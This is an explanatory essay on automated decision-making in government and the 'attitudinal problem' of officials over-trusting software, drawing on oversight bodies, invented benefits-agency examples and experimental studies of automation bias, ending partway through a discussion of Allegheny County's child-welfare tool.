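# Automated decisions in government: the attitudinal problem and the bodies that oversee it

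## How agencies automate decisions and who is meant to check them

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make, or help make, a decision about a person. Governments use it to calculate benefit payments, sort visa applications and choose which claims to investigate. Agencies usually add that an official checks the result. This check may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people who supervise a mostly reliable system tend to assume it is right and stop looking for errors. This tendency is called the attitudinal problem.

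Automated decision-making (ADM) is a broad term. *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts Australia's federal laws, applies it to any computer system that automates "part or all" of an administrative decision. A program that only matches two databases before an official opens the file therefore counts. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture he gave as a justice of the UK Supreme Court, Sales (2025) included even a computerised decision tree that guides an official through a case in stages. Artificial intelligence is one part of ADM, and simpler software also causes plenty of harm.

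### Formulas, scores and generated text

The simplest kind of ADM is a formula that determines an entitlement. A statute sets the rate of a payment, a programmer writes the rule into code, and the software works out what each claimant gets. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, uses this as its example of a traditional rules-based system. Some formulas involve more judgement. Australia now sets older people's home-care funding with an algorithm that turns the answers from an assessment interview into one of eight levels. The scoring is based on experts' estimates of what people would need, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

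Miller, writing as ombudsman of the Australian state of New South Wales, argues in his chapter *A New ‘Machinery of Government’?* that mistakes in turning law into code will probably remain the most common source of unlawful conduct in public-sector automated decision-making. Misreading a rule causes more errors in a program than in a clerk's work, because the program quickly applies the mistake to every matching case. This happened in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts incorrectly.

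A score, by contrast, ranks cases so that staff know where to look. The UK Home Office has used a "visa streaming" tool that gave entry applications a risk rating, as Sales notes. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, uses a model to score requests for advances, which new Universal Credit claimants can ask for while they wait for their first regular payment. According to *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits*, in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, DWP trained the model on past fraudulent claims, the model gives each new request a risk score, and requests above a threshold go to a member of staff.

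Automation has a clear appeal for DWP, which made 1.4 million advances in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department's assessment of whether the model treats groups fairly, rejects demanding full evidence from every applicant as inefficient. In the same document, DWP puts the model at around three times as effective as a random sample at identifying fraud risk. That is a real gain in ranking requests by risk, but it does not show how many of the people the model picks out are honest. If one request in a hundred were fraudulent (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), a model three times better than chance would still send staff 97 honest claimants for every three dishonest ones, and staff would have to tell them apart. In a letter to MPs, DWP reported that over three years its staff had reviewed and rejected around 7,000 requests that the model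 had marked as high risk.

A newer form of automation is text generated by a language model, which is software that writes prose by predicting likely next words. A language model can summarize a claimant's file or draft the reasons in a decision letter. OPC lists summaries and preliminary assessments among the ways of automating part of a decision, along with commentary on law or policy that appears while the official works. Summaries may be one of the harder forms of ADM to check, though they can look like the mildest because they contain no verdict. An official who reads a two-page summary of an eighty-page file can't tell what was left out without reading all eighty pages.

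### Full automation and decision support

In full automation, the software's output takes effect without anyone looking at the individual case. In decision support, the software recommends, ranks or summarises, and an official decides. Lawyers often describe the human's role in terms of a loop. Sales writes of a human "in the loop" who takes an active part in each decision, a human "over the loop" who supervises the system but not individual cases, and systems that leave the human out of the loop.

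OPC advises that a system that itself makes decisions under Australian legislation needs express authority from Parliament, and that the law must name a person, by position or title, who bears ultimate responsibility. Such laws usually treat every decision the software produces as that person's own. A minister or department head can therefore be legally the maker of thousands of decisions without having seen any of them. Because this person answers for the decisions but does not check them, it is better to reserve "reviewer" for the official inside the agency whose job is to check the software's output, before or after it takes effect.

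Many statutes give officials discretion. For example, an official "may" grant a licence, or must decide whether someone is a "fit and proper person". The Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies to avoid automating such decisions until they have taken independent legal advice, because the courts have not settled how far a person must exercise that discretion. Agencies have an incentive to describe their tools as decision support, because doing so avoids much of this difficulty.

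DWP says its advances model does no automated decision-making, because an employee always reviews a high-risk request and decides whether to pay. That is fair for high-risk requests, but DWP also refers to advances that it approves automatically when none of its fraud controls has flagged the request. Staff review a control group alongside the high-risk requests. Otherwise, their checks can help an honest claimant wrongly flagged by the model, but will rarely catch a fraudulent request that the model misses. This is the right priority for protecting claimants, though it falls well short of a human decision in every case.

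Decision support is harder to distinguish from automation when the official always agrees with the tool. If an official accepts all 500 recommendations they receive, claimants get the same letters that a fully automated system would have sent. The official may still have checked each case, because a careful person using an excellent tool would also accept nearly everything. The number of accepted recommendations doesn't show whether the official would have rejected a wrong one.

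### The reviewer inside and the bodies outside

Checking happens in two layers, the first of which is a reviewer inside the agency who sees individual cases. Agencies have some freedom in how they arrange this work. DWP does not show staff who review advance requests a risk rating or tell them that the model generated the referral. It also includes control-group cases in the same queue for a similar purpose, which it describes as guarding against human bias. Reviewers who do not know that the model flagged a claimant cannot defer to its judgment, although those who work the queue for long may guess that it flagged most of the cases.

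Oversight bodies are public institutions outside the agency that check its conduct. They differ considerably in what they can examine, and even more in what they can make an agency do.

An audit office examines an agency's accounts and assesses whether the public got value for its money. The UK's supreme audit institution, or highest public auditor, is the National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament. It can qualify its opinion on a department's accounts, which means stating publicly that some spending did not follow Parliament's rules. It cannot change anyone's benefit award or order a department to switch off a tool. In its *Report on Accounts* (2026), it qualified DWP's accounts for the 38th year running, with an estimated £9.7 billion overpaid through fraud and error in 2025-26, excluding the State Pension. This long run of qualifications suggests that an audit opinion does little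 to compel change, but an audit does let an outsider dispute the agency's own categories. Since 2018-19 the National Audit Office has objected to DWP blaming claimants for some overpayments that arose from undeclared benefit income, because the department's internal records already showed that income.

The National Audit Office also looks at software. Its report *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) listed one machine learning model in use at DWP and four more in development and testing.

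An ombudsman investigates complaints that an agency has treated someone unlawfully or unfairly. Many ombudsmen can also open an inquiry on their own initiative, and Miller expects that power to matter more as ADM spreads, because people complain about the outcome of a decision and may not know that software played a part in it. An ombudsman publishes findings and recommends changes, but the government decides whether to make them. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the home-care algorithm and made ten recommendations, ministers promised to consider the report carefully, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. Miller also concedes that ombudsman offices probably lack the technical staff to analyse a sophisticated model.

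A data protection authority enforces the law on personal information. In Australia, that law covers inferences about a person, accurate or not, so it applies to the risk scores used in ADM. Agencies must take reasonable steps to ensure that the information they use is accurate, complete and relevant, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that a breach can lead to regulatory action and penalties. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy policies must also describe the kinds of substantially automated decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests.

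An inspectorate compares records and working practice with a standard, usually without waiting for a complaint, and reports what it finds. Whether it can also order a remedy depends on the law that set it up. Other bodies do similar work under other names. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Use of automated decision making by government consultation paper submission* says the office's tasks include providing assurance that law enforcement agencies obey the law when they use covert and coercive powers. In Britain, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which monitors the rights of European citizens who settled there before Brexit, visited DWP to ask about the advances model. After the department showed it classified material, the IMA was assured that nationality is not a risk factor in the model (IMA, 2026). That answers a question about what goes into the score, but finding out whether staff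 notice when the score is wrong would require different evidence.

Unlike an auditor or ombudsman, a court can set a decision aside, but its view of the case is narrow. Sales explains that in judicial review, the UK procedure for challenging official decisions, judges typically ask whether the agency followed a fair process, stayed within its legal powers and reached a conclusion that a reasonable decision-maker could have reached, rather than whether the decision was correct. They do not ordinarily hear witnesses or order the agency to hand over documents, relying instead on its duty of candour, the obligation to explain the relevant facts fully. Where the law provides an appeal to a tribunal, the tribunal can often go further and decide the claim afresh. Courts can sometimes draw conclusions from small facts. Miller describes Australian immigration cases in which judges overturned decisions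 because they came too soon after the papers arrived for anyone to have read them.

### An invented benefits agency

A hypothetical agency pays a means-tested benefit and compares the earnings claimants declare with tax office wage records. Its tool flags 10,000 claims a year as overpaid and calculates a debt for each. An official receives each flagged claim before the agency sends a debt letter.

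The official's screen shows the claimant's name, the period in question, the two conflicting earnings figures and the sum the agency would recover. A banner across the top reads "overpayment identified". The claimant's file, with its payslips, letters and notes of telephone calls, is in a second tab. The agency allows ten minutes for each case, or about 1,670 hours a year for all of them, which is roughly one full-time job. The official finishes by clicking either "confirm", which sends the letter, or "cancel", which closes the flag. Either choice requires a line of explanation, which the agency's database stores with the official's name and the time.

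The arrangement is generous compared with others of its kind. Miller lists enough time, access to the source material and the power to reject the tool's output among the signs of genuine human involvement, and the hypothetical official has all three. The main thing missing is the precaution DWP takes with its advances, since the official reads the tool's conclusion before opening the file.

If the tool is reasonably good, an official who opens every file and works through the payslips will press "confirm" many times. So will an official who reads only the banner, types "earnings mismatch" and moves on. In both cases the agency can truthfully say that a person reviewed all 10,000 claims before it sent any letters. What makes such a review a real check, and who can tell whether it was one?

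## What the attitudinal problem is, and how it differs from other failures of checking

The attitudinal problem is misplaced trust in an automated tool, which might lead an official to confirm a wrong debt without checking it. An official might also confirm the debt because the error was impossible to see, or because they were tired or had forgotten the rules. All four causes lead to the same entry in the agency's database, but they need different remedies.

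The classic account of these failures is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses the people who run automated process plants and fly automated aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave people with whatever remains, usually watching the system and taking over when it fails. The irony is that the human contribution may become more crucial as the system becomes more advanced, while operators get less practice. A review three decades later, *The Ironies of Automation Still Going Strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

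In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) applied this work to the machine learning tools that now advise judges and caseworkers. Their "control problem" is the tendency of people supervising a reliable system to become complacent, over-reliant or too diffident to challenge it. They report that it seems to affect experts as much as novices and that training does little to remove it. They divide the problem into capacity, attention, attitude and the currency of skills.

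### Four ways to miss the same error

Suppose the invented benefits agency's tool treats a claimant's redundancy payment as ordinary wages. The agency's rules say redundancy payments don't count as earnings, so the claimant owes nothing. The official could miss this mistake in four ways.

The capacity problem arises when the official has no means of judging the output. If the agency replaced its simple comparison of two earnings figures with a model that estimates earnings from several hundred data fields and displays only a total, even a diligent official couldn't tell whether that total included the redundancy money. Bainbridge thought this difficulty was built into the job. She asked how a person could know which of a computer's decisions to accept if the computer was installed because human judgement wasn't good enough. She suggested that where people must check a computer's decisions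 in detail, the computer should make them using methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient.

The attentional problem is that people can't stay alert for rare events. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep watching a display for only about half an hour if little happened on it. If 4% of the agency's flags are wrong, an official who spends ten minutes on each will meet a wrong one about every four hours. By then they may have the payslip open and still miss the word "redundancy". Reading files is more active than watching a display, so the half-hour limit doesn't apply directly, but officials probably still get bored.

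Skills also fade when people don't use them, which Zerilli and colleagues call the currency problem. The official used to work out earnings by hand and knew by heart how to treat redundancy pay. After three years of clicking "confirm", they see the payment and no longer remember that it's exempt, and newer colleagues never learned that it was. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

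In the attitudinal problem, the official is alert, knows the rule and could find the payslip in seconds, but doesn't check it because the tool has been right for months.

These failures respond differently to a supervisor's feedback. If a supervisor hands the claim back and says it contains a mistake, the trusting official and the tired one will probably both find the redundancy payment, but the official who has forgotten the rule and the one looking at an unexplained total won't. If the supervisor instead announces that half of last month's flags were wrong, the trusting official will start opening files, which the tired one was already doing. In practice the failures overlap. For example, Zerilli and colleagues expect that people who can't follow how a system works will be more inclined to overrate it.

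Some officials follow a tool they don't trust. If an agency required three pages of justification to cancel a debt and one line to confirm it, a busy official might confirm debts they suspected were wrong. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, separate this kind of deference from the attitudinal problem. They cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but liked using them because the tools reduced the professional risk of a decision. They also exclude errors that come from an unreasonable workload. Telling these people to be more sceptical would accomplish very little, because a lack of scepticism isn't the cause in either case.

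### Complacency and automation bias

Trust in an automated system can cause a reviewer to make two kinds of mistake. Automation complacency is monitoring a system less because people believe it works. Automation bias is following a system's output while ignoring other evidence that contradicts it. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, examines what happens when a system fails after people have got used to it working. In that study, wrong advice triggered automation bias, while missing advice revealed complacency. The redundancy payment is a case of wrong advice. For missing advice, suppose the claimant's file also shows that the agency underpaid them last year. The tool looks only for overpayments, so an official who relies on it to find every error will miss the money the agency owes.

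Automation bias can be severe. In a simulated engine fire, Mosier and colleagues gave some pilots an automated checklist that recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of them did so, even though the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. Among pilots who used a traditional checklist, a quarter shut down the wrong engine.

Jovchevski and colleagues, who recount this experiment, split automation bias into weak and strong forms. In the weak form, people follow the output without looking at evidence they could easily have consulted, as when an official never opens the payslip. This is very close to complacency. In the strong form, people look at the contrary evidence and follow the output anyway, as when an official reads "redundancy" on the payslip, thinks the debt is probably wrong and confirms it because the tool is usually right.

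The weak form is easier to believe. Lyell and colleagues had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs on a simulated system, in some cases with incorrect automated advice. In the simpler scenarios, the incorrect advice raised errors of commission (doing something wrong) by 65.8% and errors of omission by 33.3%, compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

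To support the strong form, Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, with and without an AI tool. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the tool's. The switch improved the estimate 29 times and made a correct one wrong 38 times. Time pressure didn't make the bad switches more common, though it made the resulting errors larger. This is decent evidence that people abandon correct judgements, but the net harm was modest. The bad switches were about 7% of the assisted estimates, and experts who ignored the tool would have lost the 29 improvements.

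Klingbeil and colleagues found a bigger effect in a trust game. Players judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate, then received advice and chose whether to cooperate themselves. Among players who thought their partner was very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged them to. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

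Neither form applies if the reviewer had no real access to the contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues require that someone with the right expertise could recognise the evidence as contradictory without unreasonable effort or expense. A payslip open in another tab would qualify. If the official had to write to the employer and wait three weeks for the payslip, confirming the debt might still be bad practice, but the fault would lie with whoever designed the process.

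### The argument from reliability

Zerilli and colleagues argue that good tools can be dangerous because people trust a system more as it proves more reliable, and monitor it less as they trust it more. People therefore supervise a system worst when it is right nearly all the time, but not always. Once the system passes a threshold of better-than-human reliability, lapses in supervision stop mattering because there are almost no errors left to catch. They conclude that, in high-stakes decisions, an agency should generally not let a tool replace a person until it has passed that threshold.

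The number of wrong debts that reach claimants is N × e × (1 − d), where N is the number of flags, e is the share that are wrong and d is the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch. The figures below are invented and cover three versions of the agency's tool, each with 10,000 flags a year.

| Share of flags that are wrong | Wrong flags | Share that reviewers catch | Wrong debts sent |
|---|---|---|---|
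| 20% | 2,000 | 90% | 200 |
| 4% | 400 | 20% | 320 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 0% | 50 |

The middle tool makes a fifth as many errors as the worst one but does more damage, because its reviewers have relaxed. This depends on how much they relax. If they caught more than 50% of the middle tool's errors, it would be safer than the worst tool. At 60%, for example, only 160 wrong debts would go out. So even if people always supervise reliable systems less well, improving a tool doesn't necessarily make claimants worse off. That happens only if detection falls quickly enough to outweigh the improvement, and we need evidence about real reviewers to know whether it does.

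### How far trust explains missed errors

Trust in an automated tool tends to follow experience with it, but people have some trust in it before they use it. Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to predict how an automated aid would perform, and most expected it to do much better than a human assistant. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes then increased participants' trust in it, even though the researchers had told them that it made twice as many errors as they did themselves. People can therefore trust a tool more than its performance justifies. They can also trust it too little. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who see an algorithm err may abandon it, even when it outperforms them.

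An official responds to how reliable the tool looks, and it may look more reliable than it is. A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine finds out quickly, but an official who confirms a wrong debt might never find out, because some claimants will pay without arguing. Suppose that 400 of 10,000 flags are wrong and the official properly checks a quarter of the flags. They'll find about 100 errors. If they count every unchecked flag as correct, the tool will appear to be 99% accurate when the true figure is 96%. The fewer flags they check, the fewer errors they'll find and the more accurate the tool will look, which will seem to justify checking even less.

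The evidence that trust reduces monitoring is weaker. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies of how much people trust automation and how much they depend on it, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. Zerilli and colleagues' argument could still hold, because it depends only on the same person checking less as their own trust rises. But the low correlation means that an agency probably can't identify its complacent reviewers with a questionnaire about trust.

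People may also skip checks simply to save effort. Skitka and colleagues found only a weak relationship between believing that computers make better decisions and following a computer's wrong instructions. In their earlier work, where the contrary evidence was easy to reach, the relationship had been strong. They concluded that when evidence is harder to get, vigilance and effort matter far more than belief in the machine's authority. Reviewing benefit claims probably falls between these two cases, because the payslips are one click away but working through them takes most of the ten minutes.

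Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people let themselves be distracted only from a system they believe they can leave alone. When the system is less reliable, the neglect goes away, although the competing work is still there. The two accounts fit together fairly well, since people's beliefs about the system determine where they direct their attention, and they miss the error because their attention is elsewhere.

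People who look complacent may be learning to monitor well, which is a more awkward finding for the argument. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates how often people in a flight simulation with one automated task ought to check each task. The best schedule was the same however reliable the automation was. People using constantly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently than the model recommends, but they improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them worse. This is one model of one simulator, and an official reading case files faces quite different trade-offs. Still, it shows that a low rate of checking does not prove complacency unless someone has worked out how much checking would be right.

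### When deferring is sound reasoning

An official who defers to a better tool may be reasoning correctly. Suppose the tool is right about 96 flags in 100, the official working alone would be right about 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 13 flags in 100, with the tool right on about 9.6 and the official on about 3.6. An official who knows nothing else about the claim should therefore defer. But if officials always defer, the review corrects none of the 400 wrong debts issued each year.

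A payslip changes this calculation because it is evidence about the particular claim, while the tool's record shows how it performs on average. If the payslip plainly shows a redundancy payment, and the official knows that the tool can't distinguish redundancy from wages, the tool's 96% success rate on other claims is no reason to confirm the debt.

Jovchevski and colleagues give a similar answer to the objection that people with little confidence in their own judgement are rational to defer, and that experiments such as the one with pathologists may therefore not show bias. They respond that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's abilities warrant, however confident the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant with irregular income to be creditworthy, but defers to an AI score that marks the applicant as high risk. The officer knows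 that the system's data underrepresent gig workers, but follows the score anyway because the system has usually been accurate. This does seem to be a mistake, because the officer knows about a specific weakness that applies to this applicant. Without such knowledge, a decision to defer can turn out wrong and still have been reasonable.

Deferring to a system can also be a reasonable way to judge the facts but a poor way to do a reviewer's job. The authors accept deference where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at something they can't verify. In high-stakes cases, however, they think a reviewer owes the affected person a justification based on that person's case. "The tool is usually right" doesn't explain why a particular claimant owes money, and a reviewer who can give no other reason has added nothing to the tool's decision.

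### The better-than-human threshold

Zerilli and colleagues say complacency no longer matters once a system's reliability is "near perfect (better-than-human)", but a system can be better than human without being near perfect. In one of their own examples, software correctly predicted 75% of US Supreme Court rulings, compared with 60% for a group of 83 legal experts, so it outperformed the experts but was still wrong a quarter of the time.

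Suppose clerks at the invented agency, working by hand, used to get 10% of debts wrong. A tool that gets 4% wrong is much more accurate, but it still produces 400 wrong debts a year, many of which an attentive official could stop. The useful comparison is between the tool alone and the tool with an attentive reviewer. Complacency stops mattering only when such a reviewer would catch too few errors to justify the effort, which is a much higher standard than outperforming the clerks.

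A low average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. If 500 of the 10,000 flagged claimants had two jobs, and the tool was wrong about 200 of them and nobody else, its error rate would be 2% overall but 40% for people with two jobs.

Someone must also establish that a tool has passed the threshold. This is easy with an automatic gearbox, one of Zerilli and colleagues' examples of a system reliable enough to leave alone, because drivers notice when it fails. It is harder with benefit debts, where a correct answer exists but the agency may learn it only if the claimant objects. Some decisions have no agreed correct answer. If a licensing authority tests its tool by how often it agrees with officials' past decisions on who is a "fit and proper person", the test treats all of those decisions as correct. A tool with a perfect score would repeat the officials' mistakes, and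 the test could never show that a tool was better than the officials.

People may also assume that somebody else has done the testing. Zerilli and colleagues cite a system introduced in Washington, D.C., in 2004, which ran for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court. The AI Now Institute, a research group, attributed this to people having long assumed that the system had been rigorously validated.

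### Three ways around the problem

Zerilli and colleagues don't think people can be trained out of complacency. They recommend designing around it by using an obviously weak tool, dividing the task between person and machine, or waiting to use a tool until it is nearly perfectly reliable.

An openly weak tool keeps people alert because they know it makes mistakes. It can still be useful if it draws on information that people can't process themselves, such as patterns in a very large database of past offenders. But Bainbridge cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. She also warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep people alert, since they would stop trusting it. Zerilli and colleagues are more favourable to planting occasional errors, which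 also has uses in auditing. However, they worry about weak tools that gradually improve, because an official who was right to be wary in the first year may not notice becoming less wary over time.

They prefer to divide the task by "dynamic and complementary" allocation. Software takes the parts it does better than people, and the person keeps something substantial to do. Where both are about equally good at a part, it can pass back and forth between them, which also keeps the person's skills fresh. The automated parts must be reliable enough that nobody needs to watch them. Otherwise the person has to monitor a mostly reliable system on top of their own work, and those are the conditions in which Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency.

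In the invented agency, software could do the arithmetic and fetch the records. The official would decide whether each payment counts as earnings and whether the claimant had already declared it, without first seeing an "overpayment identified" banner. Adding a second official to the existing process would probably help less. Parasuraman and Manzey report that people tend to make less effort when they share a monitoring task with a colleague or a machine.

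Zerilli and colleagues use New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which covers treatment and lost earnings after injuries, as their real example. It handled about two million claims a year and accepted about 96% of them. Under the design they describe, software checks that a claim is complete, identifies the type of accident and uses 12 million past claims to estimate whether the corporation should accept it. The software accepts claims that score well or are simple enough, and sends the rest to staff. It can't decline a claim.

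This design is clever because the tool's mistakes mostly cost the corporation money rather than deprive injured people of cover. The attitudinal problem remains, though, for the claims that staff receive. If the software accepted three-quarters of all claims (an invented figure), staff would refuse 80,000 of the remaining 500,000, or 16%. They could reasonably come to count a referral against the claimant. Mixing control cases into the queue, as DWP does for advances, would help prevent this.

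Waiting for near-perfect reliability avoids all of this, but in the meantime the existing process keeps making mistakes that affect the people whose claims the agency handles. Suppose the agency handles 10,000 debts a year, and clerks get 10% of them wrong while the tool would get 4% wrong. Delaying the tool by a year could then mean 1,000 wrong debts instead of 400, even if nobody reviewed the tool's output.

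Choosing sensibly between these options requires knowing how much reviewers over-rely on a tool, and Zerilli and colleagues admit that they offer no way to measure this. They call it the measurement problem and leave it to other research, noting that the signs of over-reliance will differ between systems. The obvious statistic, the share of outputs that reviewers change (the override rate), can be badly misleading. If 400 of 10,000 debt flags were wrong, a perfect reviewer would cancel those 400. An official who cancelled 400 at random would have the same override rate, but would cancel only about 16 of the wrong debts, along with about 384 that claimants really owed.

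## Whether officials defer to algorithms: the experimental and field evidence

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from studies of pilots and medical staff. Officials may behave differently, because many have less experience with automated tools and more freedom to ignore them. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) examined 35 systematic reviews of AI in government for their public-sector guide, *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, and were surprised by how little of this literature dealt with automation bias. Studies that observe officials directly have mixed results.

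### Algorithms compared with human experts

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three online experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board and chose which of three teachers on trial contracts would lose her job. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her performance. About half read that a machine learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95% accurate.

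The researchers gave the teacher with the lowest score, a 4, a written evaluation that was never the worst and sometimes the best, so participants had to choose between the score and the evaluation. If people are especially inclined to defer to automation, more of them should dismiss the low-scoring teacher when the score comes from an algorithm.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
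|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among members of the public were small enough to be due to chance, but the civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. They took part just after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused many families of fraud after using an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. When asked for an example of government using algorithms, a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap shrank to 6.9% against 8.8% and was no longer significant. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that the scandal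 had made civil servants wary, which seems right.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments are good evidence that people don't automatically obey a number because a computer produced it, but weaker evidence about how reviewers behave. The written evaluation was in the same table as the score, so participants could hardly miss it. The experiments therefore tested the strong form of automation bias but couldn't detect the weak form, in which an official never opens the supporting evidence, such as a payslip. Participants also made only one decision, with a tool they had never used, so they had no chance to become complacent. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as officials gain experience of tools that work well.

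There was also no correct answer. The nearly nine in ten participants who didn't follow the score may have trusted the tool too little, since anyone who believed it was 95% accurate might have had good reason to follow it.

### Advice that fits what people already believe

Selective adherence means following an output that agrees with what the official already believed, and discounting it otherwise. Researchers studying American courts had found signs of it before the Dutch experiments. As Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recount, Stevenson found that Kentucky judges released more defendants after a 2011 reform made risk scores compulsory, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more willing to accept a low score for a white defendant than for a black one. Green and Chen found that members of the public likewise relied more on a score when it rated a black defendant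 as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. These studies compared algorithmic advice with no advice, so they couldn't show whether a human expert's advice would have had the same effect.

In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether a teacher's apparent ethnicity affected how often participants followed a score. Some participants saw the lowest score next to a typical Dutch surname, and others saw it next to "El Amrani", a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score when it counted against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, compared with 8.6% when it counted against the one with a typical Dutch surname.

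This result is often cited as evidence of selective adherence to algorithms, but it is fragile. The gap is about 14 people. It is statistically significant in a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the predicted direction (p = 0.042), but not in a two-sided test, which counts gaps in either direction (p = 0.083). Most of the gap came from participants who thought that consultants had produced the score. In that group the name raised the rate from 6.2% to 12.9%, while among those with algorithmic advice the rate rose from 10.6% to 11.6%. The experiment was too small to show that these two effects differ, but a one-point increase is very little evidence that people use an algorithm to confirm a stereotype.

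The civil servants did the opposite, and were less likely to follow the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher (5.0%) than against the Dutch one (8.3%). They may have been unusually alert to discrimination because the scandal had involved discrimination against families of foreign descent, or they may have been anxious not to look prejudiced in a survey sent by a government-owned research programme. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc favour the first explanation, but can't tell how long the effect would last.

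Officials also have professional beliefs, and *‘Just like I thought’*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, tested the role of these beliefs with 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose between two places to wait for the fleeing suspect. A mock AI system recommended one of them. The researchers knew from interviews which place most officers would choose. Cash machine robbers usually escape by motorway, for example, so officers would expect to wait near one. The system recommended the expected place in some cases and the other place in the rest, sometimes with a short explanation.

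Officers rated their trust in the recommendation at about 5.3 out of 7 when it matched professional intuition and 4.9 when it didn't. The difference is statistically reliable, and officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it. But 4.9 is still on the trusting side of the scale, so the paper's claim that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already thought is too strong. It can also be sensible to trust advice less when it contradicts your experience, because the contradiction is a reason to suspect a mistake. The experiment doesn't show which officers were right, since no suspect actually fled.

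### Biased advice in hiring and lending

Governments often rely on human reviewers to stop a tool from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested this safeguard with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow the advice of either system, and their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination.

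The Commission has described this result in two different ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", whereas EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow a biased system as a fair one. A conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues reports that they followed both kinds of advice 55% of the time, which makes the two descriptions easier to reconcile. If each decision was a choice between two people, someone who never looked at the advice would still agree with it about half the time. These professionals may not have deferred to the system at all, but they failed as a safeguard because they were no more likely to resist biased advice than fair advice.

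Some reported rates are much higher, such as the 90% in the headline of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Such rates depend heavily on the task. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview, four of whom were qualified and had equal credentials. Participants could accept a biased suggestion and still choose three well-qualified people, so they had little reason to resist it. An official who has a payslip that contradicts a debt has a much better reason to question the algorithm. None of the participants in these studies were public officials, so the results are only a rough guide to how a benefits office would behave.

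### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Pennsylvania let researchers see how officials responded to wrong scores in real cases. Call workers at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score each report from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted that a child was especially likely to end up in care, it labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, though a worker could still close it with a supervisor's approval.

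For some time the tool calculated some of its inputs incorrectly, partly because database queries wrongly returned zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with those workers saw. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among reports that a correct calculation would have labelled mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

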